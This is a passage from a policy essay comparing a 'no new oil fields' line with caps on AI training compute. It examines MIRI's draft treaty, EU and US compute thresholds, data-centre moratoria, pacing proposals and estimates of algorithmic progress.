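By this reasoning, an unbuilt data centre is the closest match for an unapproved oil field, and governments would meet the least resistance if they acted before the next round of construction. But data centres also run existing models, so refusing to allow new data centres would restrict the use of existing AI, which the line is meant to allow.

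The comparison with oil is also weak on jobs. Workers on an existing platform keep their jobs if the government refuses a new field, but researchers who train frontier models are already employed to produce the next one, so a limit would threaten existing jobs. Companies might not all lobby on the same side. A developer with the best model on the market could gain from a freeze that kept rivals from catching up, much as owners of existing oil fields would gain from higher prices if nobody opened new ones.

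The legal advantage is uncertain. A foreign company that had built a data centre to train models could argue that a limit on training had damaged its existing investment. The company might lose because it could still run inference there, but an applicant for a new oil licence couldn't make that argument at all.

"No larger training runs" is nearly as simple a demand as "no new fields", and a leader who accepted it would have to act while in office. But it needs a numerical limit in FLOP, a unit few voters know. It would also attract fewer local allies. Neighbours may object to a data centre's noise or power demand, but a training run in an existing building gives them little new to object to.

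Checking by outsiders is the part of the oil line that carries over least well to AI. Journalists can photograph a data centre, but they can't tell from the picture whether the chips inside are training a model or running one. They would need records, or a law requiring developers to report. The oil line could rely on an existing public procedure, but one would have to be created for AI.

### Approvals after 2021

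Even with these advantages, the line against new oil and gas did not stop governments from approving more projects. A study by the Stockholm Environment Institute and Oil Change International, reported in IntelliNews' *Rich nations new oil and gas approvals to breach 1.5°C Paris threshold*, found that fossil fuel projects approved in 2022 and 2023 could emit more than 24 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide over their lifetimes. The Production Gap Report (2025) found that governments planned to produce 120% more fossil fuels in 2030 than a 1.5°C pathway allows, up from 110% two years earlier.

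Governments also kept issuing exploration licences. IISD's monthly monitor recorded 200 new ones worldwide in the four months to February 2025. The United States alone awarded 74 in April 2026, according to a notice beside IISD's *Existing oil, gas and coal extraction sites need to be closed down*. In 2024 Green and colleagues had cited US membership of an alliance against new coal power as proof that such alliances can grow. Licence counts can mislead, however, because burning all the fuel covered by those 74 would release 35.5 million tonnes of carbon dioxide, less than a thousandth of annual global emissions.

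The figures show that publishing an authoritative finding was not enough to stop expansion. They don't prove that the finding had no effect, because governments might have approved even more fields without it, and the energy crisis after Russia's invasion of Ukraine in 2022 gave them a separate reason to approve new ones.

### Seven times the carbon budget

In October 2026 Oil Change International (2026) published an updated calculation for fields and mines that are already developed. If their owners extracted everything, the fuel would release 897 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide. The remaining budget for 1.5°C is 130 billion tonnes, which Beer (2026), in *Existing Fossil Projects Put 1.5°C Far Out of Reach*, explains is the amount that leaves a one-in-two chance of staying within the limit. So

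897 / 130 ≈ 6.9

or nearly seven times the budget. Developed gas fields alone exceed it.

The ratio will rise even if nobody approves another project. The budget equals about three years of current emissions, or roughly 43 billion tonnes a year. Take one more year from both numbers and the result is

(897 − 43) / (130 − 43) ≈ 10

The new approvals make little difference to this. Projects approved in 2022 and 2023 account for 24 billion tonnes, less than 3% of the total. If governments had refused them all, existing fields and mines would still hold more than six times the budget.

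This is consistent with the finding that the world needs no new fields. The world already has far too many, and in the IEA's scenario some owners close theirs early and leave oil in the ground. In June 2026, Climate Analytics (2026) again found no need for new oil and gas fields, in a scenario where fossil fuel use halves by 2035.

The October 2026 calculation builds on a study, reported by IISD in 2022, that had already found that stopping new development was not enough and that existing sites would have to close early. Campaigners chose "no new" partly because it was easier to ask for. Green and colleagues hoped that winning it would weaken the industry and make it possible to ask for early closures later. Governments never agreed to "no new" widely enough to test that hope, and campaigners are now asking for both at once.

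Oil Change International wants governments to refuse new fossil fuel projects and plan the early closure of existing ones, with wealthy countries going first. Climate Analytics' *End of the Pipeline* calls for the richest producers to start cutting output now and end it within 20 years. Dunne's *What is in the global 'roadmap' for transitioning away from fossil fuels?* (2026) describes the roadmap Brazil has produced, and Oil Change International's *Fossil Fuel Transition Roadmaps* (2026) tracks what individual countries announce.

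### The cost of exempting what exists

Any rule that exempts existing stock becomes weaker while people argue about it, because every field that a government approves in the meantime is also exempt. Announcing a cut-off date also gives companies a reason to hurry. With AI, if governments took five years to agree on a training limit that exempted existing models, they would exempt five more years of models, including the ones developers had rushed to finish.

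With AI, however, such a delay would do a different kind of damage. Carbon dioxide accumulates, so each exempt oil field uses up a little more of a budget that scientists can estimate. Those who want a limit on AI training fear that a model will cross a threshold and become dangerous. On their view, the exemption does little harm until one of the exempt models is dangerous, and the harm could then be catastrophic.

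Campaigners against oil have also been able to demand, as a fallback, that existing fields close early. A government can order a field to close, compensate the owner if it must, and send someone to check that the pumps have stopped. There is no equivalent for AI because, as Barnett observes, no state can currently prove it has deleted a model. Retiring existing models early therefore could not make up for a training limit that came too late.

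## Where laws and treaty drafts put a line for AI

In March 2023, shortly after OpenAI released GPT-4, the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that works on catastrophic risks, published an open letter. It called on all AI labs to pause the training of systems "more powerful than GPT-4" for at least six months, and on governments to impose a moratorium if the labs refused. More than 30,000 people signed, including the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and Elon Musk. They did not ask for GPT-4 to be withdrawn, so they were already proposing to stop new training while leaving existing models in use.

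None of the leading labs paused, and Musk announced a new AI company, xAI, that July. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said in April that the company was not yet training GPT-5, but complained that the letter lacked technical detail about where to pause. The complaint was fair because OpenAI had kept GPT-4's training compute secret, so a rival could not tell whether its own next run would be larger.

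Later appeals were not much more exact. Scher and colleagues describe a 2025 statement, signed by tens of thousands of people, that called for a ban on superintelligence until scientists broadly agree it is safe and the public strongly supports it. The statement does not identify a training run to stop. In July 2026, more than 1,000 employees of frontier AI companies asked the US government to support work on tools for pacing automated AI development. *How to pace the US frontier* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) defines "pacing" as controlling when developers build AI above a specified capability level, but someone still has to specify that level.

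### Thresholds that trigger duties

Lawmakers have drawn more exact lines than campaigners, but they have used training compute only to decide who has extra duties. None of the main laws bans a training run for being too large.

The European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if its training used more than 10^25 FLOP. The developer then has to notify the European Commission, test the model, reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the model against theft. The developer can contest this classification, and the Commission can add models that fall below the threshold. Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues point out in *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) that the Commission can also change the threshold without a full vote of the European Parliament. Developers with models already on the market in August 2025 got two more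 years to comply, whereas the MIRI draft would give existing models a lasting exemption.

President Biden's Executive Order 14110 of October 2023 required developers to report training runs above 10^26 FLOP to the US government. For models trained mainly on biological sequences such as DNA, the threshold was 10^23. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025. California later used the 10^26 threshold in its Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53). Developers who train models above that threshold must publish a report on each new frontier model and tell the state about critical safety incidents, and the largest ones must also publish their safety plans. Ziosi (2026), in *Trust but Verify*, expects the way California carries out the law to affect AI governance well beyond the state.

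Even a threshold that triggers duties rather than a ban can be controversial. In October 2026 David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, attacked a draft bill written by Anthropic that would class models above 10^25 FLOP as frontier models. According to 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (2026), he thought it would eventually cover most of Silicon Valley. TechSpot's *Anthropic wants AI models blocked only if they threaten over $1 billion* (2026) reports that regulators could block a model above the threshold only if it also threatened more than $1 billion in damage, or more than 50 deaths or serious injuries. Regulators would therefore use compute to decide which models to examine and expected harm to decide which to block, whereas a ban on large training runs has to use a single number for both decisions.

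These laws are good evidence that governments can define training compute and that companies can count it, but weak evidence that governments would accept a ban, because a company that dislikes a reporting duty can still comply and keep training.

### Four proposed bans

Actual bans appear only in proposals from researchers and campaigners. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compares eight plans for international agreements and finds numerical caps in four: Scher's plan, Al Ramiah's plan, *A Narrow Path* by Andrea Miotti and colleagues, and *Keep the Future Human* by Anthony Aguirre. The last column below applies MIRI's estimate of chip speed to a cluster of 10,000 H100s.

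| Proposal | Ban on training above (FLOP) | Monitoring or licensing from (FLOP) | Time to reach the ban on 10,000 H100s |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scher and colleagues | 10^24 | 10^22 | 28 hours |
| Al Ramiah and colleagues | 10^25 | none given | 12 days |
| Miotti and colleagues | 10^27 | 10^25 | 3.2 years |
| Aguirre | 10^27 | 10^25 | 3.2 years |

The second row is less certain than it looks. Al Ramiah and colleagues want to prevent training above some threshold, but they mention 10^25 only as an example of an initial ceiling that would trigger closer scrutiny. Still, Koopmanschap co-wrote both papers, so his later reading of 10^25 as a ban deserves some weight.

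The highest cap is a thousand times the lowest. MIRI estimates that a 10^24 run costs around a million dollars, so a 10^27 run would cost around a billion dollars if cost rises in proportion to compute. A ban at 10^27 would affect only a few very rich companies, while a ban at 10^24 would also affect start-ups and some universities. The people who drafted these caps all fear superintelligence, but they have no agreed method for choosing a cap.

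Miotti and Aguirre would also limit how fast a cluster can calculate, to 10^19 and 10^20 FLOP per second respectively. The reason is easy to see from the division. At Aguirre's limit, a run of 10^27 FLOP takes

10^27 / 10^20 = 10^7 seconds

or about 116 days. At Miotti's it takes more than three years. A developer who decided to break the agreement would need at least that long, which gives inspectors time to notice.

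A low cap is harder to police. Koopmanschap and Barten find that outsiders can still detect most sites with at least 10,000 H100s, mainly by spotting cooling equipment in satellite images, but that smaller sites are much harder to detect. A thousand H100s could reach 10^24 FLOP in 12 days, so the draft by Scher and colleagues can't rely on satellites and has to control far smaller clusters.

### The MIRI draft in detail

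The Scher draft, written at MIRI, sorts training runs into three bands by compute. Runs below 10^22 FLOP need no approval. Sixteen H100s would take about a week to reach that limit, so hobbyists are unlikely to cross it by accident. Training above 10^24 FLOP is illegal. For runs in between, a government has to report the run in advance and give officials the training code, supervised access to the data and an estimate of the compute. Inspectors from the United States and China must be physically present, and each must approve the run in writing. They also check that the run uses only methods on an approved list, and officials can halt it if the model starts to show worrying abilities.

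The draft treaty lets people keep using existing models of any size. MIRI counted between 50 and 100 models trained with more than 10^24 FLOP by the middle of 2025. Many of their developers had published the weights, so Scher and colleagues concluded that nobody could stop people from using them, but that governments could stop large modifications. The draft therefore sets a separate ceiling of 10^23 FLOP for post-training. It exempts existing models partly because governments could not enforce a ban on using them, and partly because MIRI judged in 2025 that frontier models were not yet dangerous in the relevant sense. Anyone who proposed the treaty today would have to make that judgement again for much stronger models. Unlike the IEA, MIRI did not work out whether the existing stock would meet people's needs.

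The draft also allows exceptions for activities such as safety evaluations, self-driving vehicles and medical technology. Officials could approve even a run above 10^24 for these purposes, unless the United States or China vetoed it. A self-driving system is fairly easy to tell from a general-purpose model, but a medical model is harder to distinguish because a developer might want to train it on a large amount of general text, which could make it good at many other things.

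*A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, on the website of the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, is more permissive about medium-sized training runs than the version by Scher and colleagues. If officials do not respond within 30 days, the developer may go ahead, unless the officials extend the deadline. Exceptions need a two-thirds vote of a 15-member council. In the version by Scher and colleagues, silence never counts as approval, and the council starts with two members, the United States and China. Two members can decide faster than 15, but every other country would have to accept limits that those two control.

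MIRI deliberately set the cap below the frontier, partly because nobody knows how much compute a dangerous system would need. It compares this to driving in fog towards a cliff at an unknown distance, where the right response is to brake. It also thought that frontier models in 2025 might already be close to some dangerous abilities, including helping with biological weapons. It expected a treaty to take one or two years to come into force, by which time better methods would make it possible to train more capable models with 10^24 FLOP. MIRI admits that the number is still a gamble.

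Scher and colleagues find precedents in arms control. The Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 set limits below what navies already had, and the signatories scrapped dozens of large warships. The comparison is only partly apt, since the AI draft wouldn't require developers to scrap existing models. With a cap below the frontier, the best existing models would probably remain the best in the world for some time, because new ones would be smaller. The MIRI line is therefore closer to "no new fields" than a cap above the largest run so far, which would let developers keep surpassing existing models until they reached the cap.

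### When to relax the limit

The oil line needs no end date because demand for oil gradually fades in the IEA's scenario. Demand for AI training wouldn't fade in the same way, and many of the people restrained by a limit would be waiting for it to be lifted. Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, asks when governments should raise the cap. None of the arms-control and environmental treaties Finke surveyed sets criteria for deciding that its goal has been met, and they mostly regulate how a country can leave early.

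Finke compares possible conditions by how accurately they track the danger, how easily governments can verify them, how much freedom they leave to each country and whether they have worked before. Accurate conditions are hard to verify. Finke rates only progress in safety research and in society's readiness highly for accuracy, but experts disagree about how much progress would be enough. A fixed date is trivial to verify but barely tracks the danger, and developers could spend the year before it preparing for a sudden burst of training.

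Finke proposes putting off the decision. The agreement would run for five years, during which a new organisation would propose conditions for relaxing the cap. If governments could not agree on the conditions by then, they could extend the agreement for two years or end it. A country could withdraw earlier in extraordinary circumstances, with four months' notice. The fastest construction of a frontier data centre so far took about four months, so Finke chose that notice period to let a signatory respond if a country outside the agreement began to catch up.

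This is probably easier to sign than a ban without an end date, but any government that wants the agreement to fail only has to withhold its consent after five years. Scher and colleagues want the halt to last until researchers have spent years successfully solving safety problems and experts agree that the methods work, which could take decades. They think five years might reduce the risk substantially but still be too short. Whichever length governments choose, some could break the agreement or leave it, as happened with the naval treaty. Finke recounts that several signatories broke that treaty, in spirit or outright, and that Japan then gave notice that it was leaving.

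### What counts as a new model

A ban on new models that allows existing ones must distinguish between the two. Developers can make a better model from an existing one in at least four ways: fine-tuning, continued pre-training, distillation and merging.

Scher and colleagues deal with the first two by definition. Any training of a model that existed before the agreement counts as post-training, even if the developer simply resumes pre-training, so the 10^23 ceiling applies. For a model with 100 billion active parameters, the ceiling would allow

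10^23 / (6 × 10^11) ≈ 1.7 × 10^11 tokens

or about 170 billion. A developer who originally trained such a model on 10 trillion tokens could add less than 2% to that in one run.

Read literally, the words "in one run" apply the ceiling to each run separately, so a developer could do ten runs of 9 × 10^22 one after another and add 9 × 10^23 in total. Inspectors would have to approve each run and could refuse. Runs below 10^22 need no approval, but a hundred of them would take about two years on a cluster small enough to escape monitoring. To close this gap, a treaty would have to count all the training done on a model since the agreement began.

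Under the European Commission's July 2025 guidelines for the AI Act, a company that modifies somebody else's general-purpose model becomes the provider of a new model if the modification uses more than a third of the original's training compute. For an original trained with 10^26 FLOP, the limit is 3.3 × 10^25 FLOP, 330 times MIRI's ceiling. When the original developer keeps training its own model, the Commission treats the result as the same model, however much compute the extra training uses.

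That works for the EU because its rule decides who is responsible for a model, and the original developer's duties continue as the model changes. But if a ban exempted existing models and used the same definition, a developer could keep training one old model for years, far past the frontier, without ever producing a "new" one. California's law sensibly adds later modifications to a model's total compute, but it also requires a fresh report for a "substantially modified" model without giving a number for "substantially".

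Distillation is training one model, the student, on the answers of another, the teacher. The student can gain a good part of the teacher's ability with much less compute. Lifland and colleagues argue that slowing American companies would therefore also slow Chinese ones, which would have weaker models to distil from. Scher and colleagues count only the computation that adjusts a model's parameters, so the student's training counts but the teacher's answers appear not to. A teacher with a trillion active parameters would use about 2 × 10^24 FLOP of inference to write a trillion tokens, which is twice the limit before the student's training begins. The EU guidelines do count the compute that a developer spends on generating training data.

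Merging combines the weights of two or more models, in the simplest case by averaging them. It takes roughly one operation per parameter for each model, so it would fall below any practical compute threshold. Averaging also falls outside the MIRI definition of a training run, which requires learning or search. The list of approved methods doesn't restrict merging either, because it applies only above 10^22. A drafter could add up the compute that went into all the merged models, but then someone might turn two permitted models into a forbidden one in a few minutes on an ordinary computer.

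### Old power plants and the word "modification"

American air pollution law shows the risk of leaving such a definition loose. In the Clean Air Act amendments of 1970 and 1977, Congress set stricter standards for new power plants and factories than for existing ones. To stop owners from rebuilding old plants under the weaker standards, it applied the stricter ones to any "modification", meaning a physical or operational change that increased emissions. The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) then exempted routine maintenance, repair and replacement.

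Owners and regulators have argued about these words ever since. Wisconsin Electric wanted to replace major parts of an ageing coal plant so that it could run for many more years, and in 1990 a federal appeals court agreed with the EPA that this was not routine. In 1999 the federal government began suing other power companies over similar work. In 2003 the EPA tried to settle the dispute with a rule that treated replacing equipment as routine if it cost no more than 20% of the value of the unit. A court struck the rule down in 2006 because the law Congress wrote covered "any physical change".

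The courts also had to decide what counted as an increase in emissions. Duke Energy argued that its projects were not modifications because they did not raise the plants' hourly emissions, although they allowed the plants to run for more hours, which would raise the yearly total. In 2007 the Supreme Court held that regulators could use the yearly figure. An AI rule could raise a similar dispute. A developer might change an old model so that it scores no better on a short test but can work for days without help, and a regulator would have to decide whether that was an improvement.

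The Clean Air Act gave owners a reason to keep old plants running for decades, which was bad for the air because new plants were cleaner. With a line between new training and the use of existing AI, governments would want companies to keep their old models. But a company would have the same reason as the plant owners to rebuild an old model piece by piece and call it maintenance. MIRI's fixed ceiling protects against this better than a word like "substantial", though developers would surely learn to work just below it.

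### New data centres as a physical line

Governments can avoid many of these problems by drawing the line at buildings. Data centres are easy to see, and their owners need permits and a grid connection. In March 2026 Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez proposed a national moratorium on new AI data centres until Congress passed safeguards. A month earlier, legislators in New York had introduced a bill to stop new permits for three years.

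Maine got the furthest that spring, when its legislature passed a moratorium in April on data centres above 20 megawatts. Governor Janet Mills vetoed it because it had no exemption for a project planned at a former paper mill in Jay. So people disagreed about which projects counted as existing even when the rule applied to buildings. The North Sea field Rosebank, which has a licence but no approval, raises the same difficulty for a line between new and existing oil projects.

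Supporters of these moratoria worry mostly about electricity bills, water, noise and jobs, and only some worry about superintelligence. These concerns bring the proposals local support that a FLOP limit would lack, but they also make the proposals poorly suited to limiting frontier training. By Koopmanschap and Barten's figures, 10 megawatts can power about 10,000 H100s, so a data centre at Maine's 20-megawatt limit could hold about 20,000. At MIRI's estimate of chip speed, it could perform 10^24 FLOP in 14 hours and 6 × 10^26 in a year, sixty times the EU's threshold.

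Under a moratorium, developers could also still train larger models in every finished data centre. The moratorium would still slow frontier development if they needed more chips than their existing sites could hold. But developers would then have to divide those chips between the next training run and the people who use existing AI, who might well lose out.

### The bills before Congress

By early December 2026, members of Congress had proposed three serious bills on frontier AI. All three would set up a new regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026, *The strongest AI bills yet*). None is law, and none contains a permanent cap on training like MIRI's.

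Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act draws its line at release and would require developers to get approval before releasing an advanced model. Representative Lori Trahan's FRONTIER Act sets no binding federal safety standards. The SAFE AI Act goes further than either. Congresswoman Sara Jacobs' *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026) announced its outline on 19 November, and a discussion draft followed. Government evaluators would work inside AI companies and test models before the companies used them, even internally. This comes closer to limiting training than a release rule does, because a company can use an unreleased model to build the next one.

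The SAFE draft would also let the government make companies follow "bounds on the rate of growth in capabilities or on inputs". Compute is an input, so officials could in principle use this power to cap training runs. Congress would then leave the number to a regulator, which could revise it faster than Congress could, but the regulator's next director could also raise it. The power to order an emergency halt would begin almost at once, but most of the measures would start only after 18 months, a delay that Hashim and colleagues call the bill's biggest problem.

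### A wait between generations

Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, wants developers to slow down but does not want a line that they may never cross. *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026), published in September, called for slower gains in capability so that work on the risks could keep up. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), published in November, outlined legislation that includes risk assessments, audits, evaluators inside companies and a speed limit on AI that improves AI. Amodei still rejects a pause as infeasible and undesirable, because authoritarian states might build powerful AI first, the benefits are large and, in Amodei's view, careful developers can build it safely.

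The speed limit is a compulsory wait before a developer can use a new frontier model to help make the next one. Parekh (2026), in the newsletter *AI*, reports that the proposed legal wait is 60 to 90 days and that Anthropic has adopted a 14-day wait for itself. Anthropic also delayed pre-training its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) reports the delay.

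How much a wait slows progress depends on how long a generation takes to build. If building takes T days and the wait is W days, and nobody starts on the next model during the wait, the number of generations per year is

365 / (T + W)

| Days to build a generation | Generations per year, no wait | With a 14-day wait | With a 90-day wait |
|---|---|---|---|
| 180 | 2.0 | 1.9 | 1.4 |
| 60 | 6.1 | 4.9 | 2.4 |
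| 14 | 26 | 13 | 3.5 |

At two generations a year, Anthropic's 14-day wait hardly matters. The wait matters mainly if AI cuts the time per generation to weeks, which is the runaway process that Amodei wants to prevent. A 90-day wait would then limit developers to about four generations a year. It would slow them less than the table suggests, because they could keep working with the previous model during the wait.

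The plan does not limit how much better each generation can be, and every new model is added to the permitted ones once its wait is over, so the plan could not support a claim that existing AI is enough. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, agrees with Amodei that a federal law should leave states free to go further, but considers Anthropic's safety standards badly inadequate and objects that the company is still racing towards superintelligence. On the day the November essay appeared, OpenAI's leaders proposed agreed limits on ability itself, measured by how well a model predicts text. Amodei's plan also needs a measure of this kind, because a developer could otherwise avoid the wait by calling its next model an update.

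## What measurements show about training compute as the line

Laws and treaty drafts mostly count training compute instead of measuring what models can do. Compute can be estimated before a run begins, and Ansari explains in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) that it is easier to find, withhold and count than data, algorithms or finished models. A big run needs a building full of chips and a lot of electricity, and governments can restrict who buys the chips.

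Outsiders can so far check compute only roughly. Software has identified AI training from a cluster's power use and network traffic with 95% accuracy, but nobody has systematically tested it on operators trying to avoid detection. Ansari finds that the EU, the United States and Britain have all relied on developers' own figures, with no independent technical way to verify them. Nvidia's H100 chips already contain counters for the operations they perform, but a counter that a rival government could trust would take between 18 months and four years to develop, and another four years to spread widely enough.

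When developers disclose too little about how they trained a model, researchers have to estimate its training compute. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks trends in AI, keeps a list of models trained with more than 10^25 FLOP. It looks for candidates partly by checking which models score as high on tests as those known to be above that threshold. So people who want to use compute as a stand-in for ability sometimes have to infer the compute from test scores.

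Among the largest models, training compute and performance do go together. *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* (Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson, 2026) compared 809 models released between October 2022 and March 2025 on MMLU-Pro, a hard multiple-choice exam in many academic subjects. For models from the same developer and period, ten times the compute raised the log-odds of the score by 0.79, enough to take a model from 50% of questions correct to about 69%. The compute used to train the top-scoring models grew almost 5,000-fold over the full period, and scale accounts for 80% to 90% of their performance.

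Across all 809 models, however, compute explains only about a third of the differences in score. Even within one company, and after adjusting for release date, models near the top of the range for compute efficiency were 41 times as efficient as those near the bottom. Compute is therefore a good guide to who is at the frontier, but it doesn't reliably show how good a particular model is.

### What scaling laws predict

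Researchers call the regularity behind these results a scaling law. If developers keep their method fixed and add compute, the model's loss falls along a smooth curve. Loss measures how badly the model predicts the next token. A common form of the curve is

L = E + a × C^(−b)

where L is the loss, C the compute and E the part that no training can remove, because nobody can predict text perfectly. The constants a and b come from experiments. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, found a b of about 0.093 for the Transformer, the design behind most current language models. Since 10^(−0.093) is about 0.81, ten times the compute removes roughly a fifth of the avoidable loss.

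This makes the loss of large runs fairly predictable. Loss is an average over all the tokens in a text, most of which have little to do with anything useful or dangerous. A slightly lower loss might mean that a model has become better at placing commas or at finding security flaws in a bank's software. Loss also depends on the test text, so figures from different datasets aren't comparable.

Test scores follow a different curve, staying near the bottom while a test is too hard, then rising steeply and flattening out near the top. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025) note in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* that forecasting is especially hard before the steep rise begins. A government that fears a particular ability needs above all to know where that rise begins, which a scaling law for loss does not predict.

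### Estimates of algorithmic progress

Scaling laws hold for a fixed method, and methods keep improving. The best-known estimate of how fast comes from *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models*, which Anson Ho and several co-authors published in 2024. They fitted a statistical model to 231 language models from 2012 to 2023. As *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) reports, the pre-training compute needed for a fixed performance halved every 8.4 months, with a 95% interval of 4.5 to 14.3 months. Over a year, that is a saving of

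2^(12/8.4) ≈ 2.7

which is where the usual "three times a year" comes from. The interval corresponds to between 1.8 and 6.3 times. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) still gives 2 to 6 times, and cites a 2024 study for it.

Most later estimates are higher, partly because they include some of the gains from post-training. Individual tests become too easy within a year or two, so the *Rosetta Stone* team first combined 38 of them into a single scale, the basis of the Epoch Capabilities Index, and placed 179 models on it. Next they looked at families of models that share a method and differ mainly in size. This gave them k, the ability a model gains per unit of (logarithmic) compute. Frontier models also improved by an amount that extra compute could not explain, Δb per year, which they attributed to better methods and data. The yearly saving in compute is then

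exp(Δb / k) = exp(0.297 / 0.168) ≈ 6

The answer depends heavily on k, which comes from only twelve models, all of them Meta's. The saving is 4 or 5 times a year with the first two generations of Llama models and 20 times with Llama 3.1. The confidence intervals for the three families range from 1 to 50, and Ho and colleagues distrust the Llama 3.1 figure but cannot identify what is wrong with it. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) also cites an existing estimate of about six times a year for modern models.

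MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) gives the highest of the prominent figures. Its author, Aaron Scher, who also led work on the draft treaty, traced the least compute that anyone had needed to reach each level of ability, using models from 2023 to 2025. That compute fell by a factor of 16 per year for the median level, and by a factor of 60 in a weighted average. Overall, Scher expected a factor of about 20 for the following year, with an 80% range of 2 to 200. In a comment on the forum LessWrong, one reader of the full post thought 60 was too high and 3 too low.

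"Catch-up" means matching an ability that someone has already reached. This is usually easier than reaching it first, partly because developers can distil larger models. If training compute were capped below the frontier, catch-up would probably be the right thing to measure, since larger existing models would remain in use. Once the smaller models had caught up, further progress would presumably be slower.

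In *The least understood driver of AI progress*, published by Epoch AI in February 2026, Ho reviewed the evidence and sharply criticized all of it, including Ho's own work. The error bars run from 1.1 to 300 times a year, and there are so few data points that some pairs of models give absurd results. For example, GPT-5 came out a month after Grok 4 and performed similarly with about a fifth of the training compute, which would imply a yearly factor of 5^12, or about 240 million. Parker Whitfill has argued that the 2024 paper may have overstated the growth rate by a factor of up to nine. Ho's best guess, counting all training, is still about 10 times a year, with an 80% range of 2 to 50.

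Some evidence supports the older figure. *Price of Progress* (2025), by Gundlach and others, measured how fast the price of running a model that reaches a fixed score is falling and, after subtracting the effect of cheaper hardware, attributed about a threefold yearly gain to better methods among openly published models. In 2025, Amodei guessed the gain was about fourfold a year, according to *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*. It would be irresponsible to write any of these numbers into a treaty as a constant. But nearly all the central estimates are about threefold or more, and even a threefold yearly gain would erode a fixed cap within a decade.

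### What a cap of 10^24 would allow later

Suppose governments ban training above 10^24 FLOP, as MIRI's draft would, and methods improve by a factor of r each year. After t years, the largest permitted run is worth

10^24 × r^t

in today's terms. To match a run M times larger than the cap, developers have to wait

t = log(M) / log(r)

years. For some time the largest known run was xAI's Grok 4, at about 5 × 10^26 FLOP by Epoch AI's estimate. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra has since passed it. Parekh, citing *New York Times* figures based on Epoch AI's estimates, puts Astra at nearly 10^27, some fifty million times the compute of GPT-1 in 2018.

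| Yearly gain from better methods | Worth of a 10^24 run after two years (FLOP) | Years to match Grok 4 | Years to match GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 times | 4 × 10^24 | 9.0 | 10.0 |
| 3 times | 9 × 10^24 | 5.7 | 6.3 |
| 6 times | 4 × 10^25 | 3.5 | 3.9 |
| 10 times | 10^26 | 2.7 | 3.0 |
| 20 times | 4 × 10^26 | 2.1 | 2.3 |
| 50 times | 2.5 × 10^27 | 1.6 | 1.8 |

Doubling the size of the largest training run adds only a few months to the time a cap would last, whereas lowering the rate of progress from 10 times a year to 3 times a year doubles it. That time therefore depends more on the rate of progress than on the exact size of today's largest run, but the rate is much harder to measure.

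The same amount of training compute can produce a better model in a later year, whereas an oil field gains no oil after it is approved. OpenAI trained GPT-3 in 2020 and gpt-oss-20b in 2025 with about the same compute, and Epoch AI finds that the newer model does substantially better on MMLU, an older and easier version of the exam that Mertens and colleagues used.

Growth in hardware also changes what a threshold covers. By Epoch AI's count, the first notable model above 10^26 FLOP was Grok 3, in February 2025. On current trends there will be about 30 such models by the start of 2027 and more than 200 by 2030, so a threshold that once covered a single exceptional model will cover routine ones. The 2023 open letter asked labs not to train models more powerful than GPT-4. Lee found in *Today's largest data center can do more than 20 GPT-4-scale training runs* (2025) that by December 2025 the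 largest data centre could perform more than 20 training runs of GPT-4's size every month. Lee expects a Microsoft site to manage 225 a month by the end of 2027.

### Whether methods would improve as fast under a cap

The table is based on the assumption that a cap would not slow improvements in methods, but Gundlach and colleagues give a reason to doubt this. They trained small models with and without the main innovations of the past decade. Most of these innovations saved little compute, less than tenfold combined. But the advantage of switching from the LSTM, an older design, to the Transformer grew with the size of the run. The Transformer was about 6 times as efficient as the LSTM at 10^15 FLOP and 26 times as efficient at 3 × 10^16.

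Gundlach and colleagues extended the curve to 2023 compute budgets and found that two changes accounted for 88% of the efficiency gain they could reconstruct, measured on a logarithmic scale. These were the Transformer and a better balance between model size and the amount of data. If this is right, much of the progress that earlier studies attributed to a stream of new ideas came from using more compute with a few existing ones. They conclude that limits on compute, including legal limits, could slow algorithmic progress substantially, in which case a cap would stay effective for longer than the table suggests.

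The argument is plausible, but it extrapolates a very long way. The experiments stopped at about 10^18 FLOP, a millionth of MIRI's cap, and left out reinforcement learning. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) raises the further difficulty that researchers may have favoured methods that work best at large scale because they expected compute to keep growing. Under a cap, they would have good reason to look for methods that work well just below it.

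Small models have improved quickly. Mertens and colleagues find that the compute needed to score 15% on MMLU-Pro, adjusted for lucky guesses, fell 50-fold among the main developers in just over two years. With smaller developers included, it fell almost 8,000-fold. Ho suspects that much of the gain comes from better data, which a limit on compute would not directly restrict, and points out that models improved in 2025 without much growth in training compute.

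The *Rosetta Stone* figures give a rough estimate of how much a cap on training compute would slow progress. Frontier models gained about 0.55 units of ability per year on that scale, and would still have gained about 0.3 with compute held constant. On that central estimate, a cap at the size of today's largest run would remove a little under half of yearly progress, but the uncertainty is wide enough that it could remove four-fifths or only a tenth. These figures depend on the assumption that better methods help equally at every scale, which Gundlach and colleagues dispute.

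### Restricting research as well

The treaty's drafters would restrict some research and lower the threshold as methods improve. Barnett thinks governments would need to restrict some research if they wanted to hold AI back for more than a few months.

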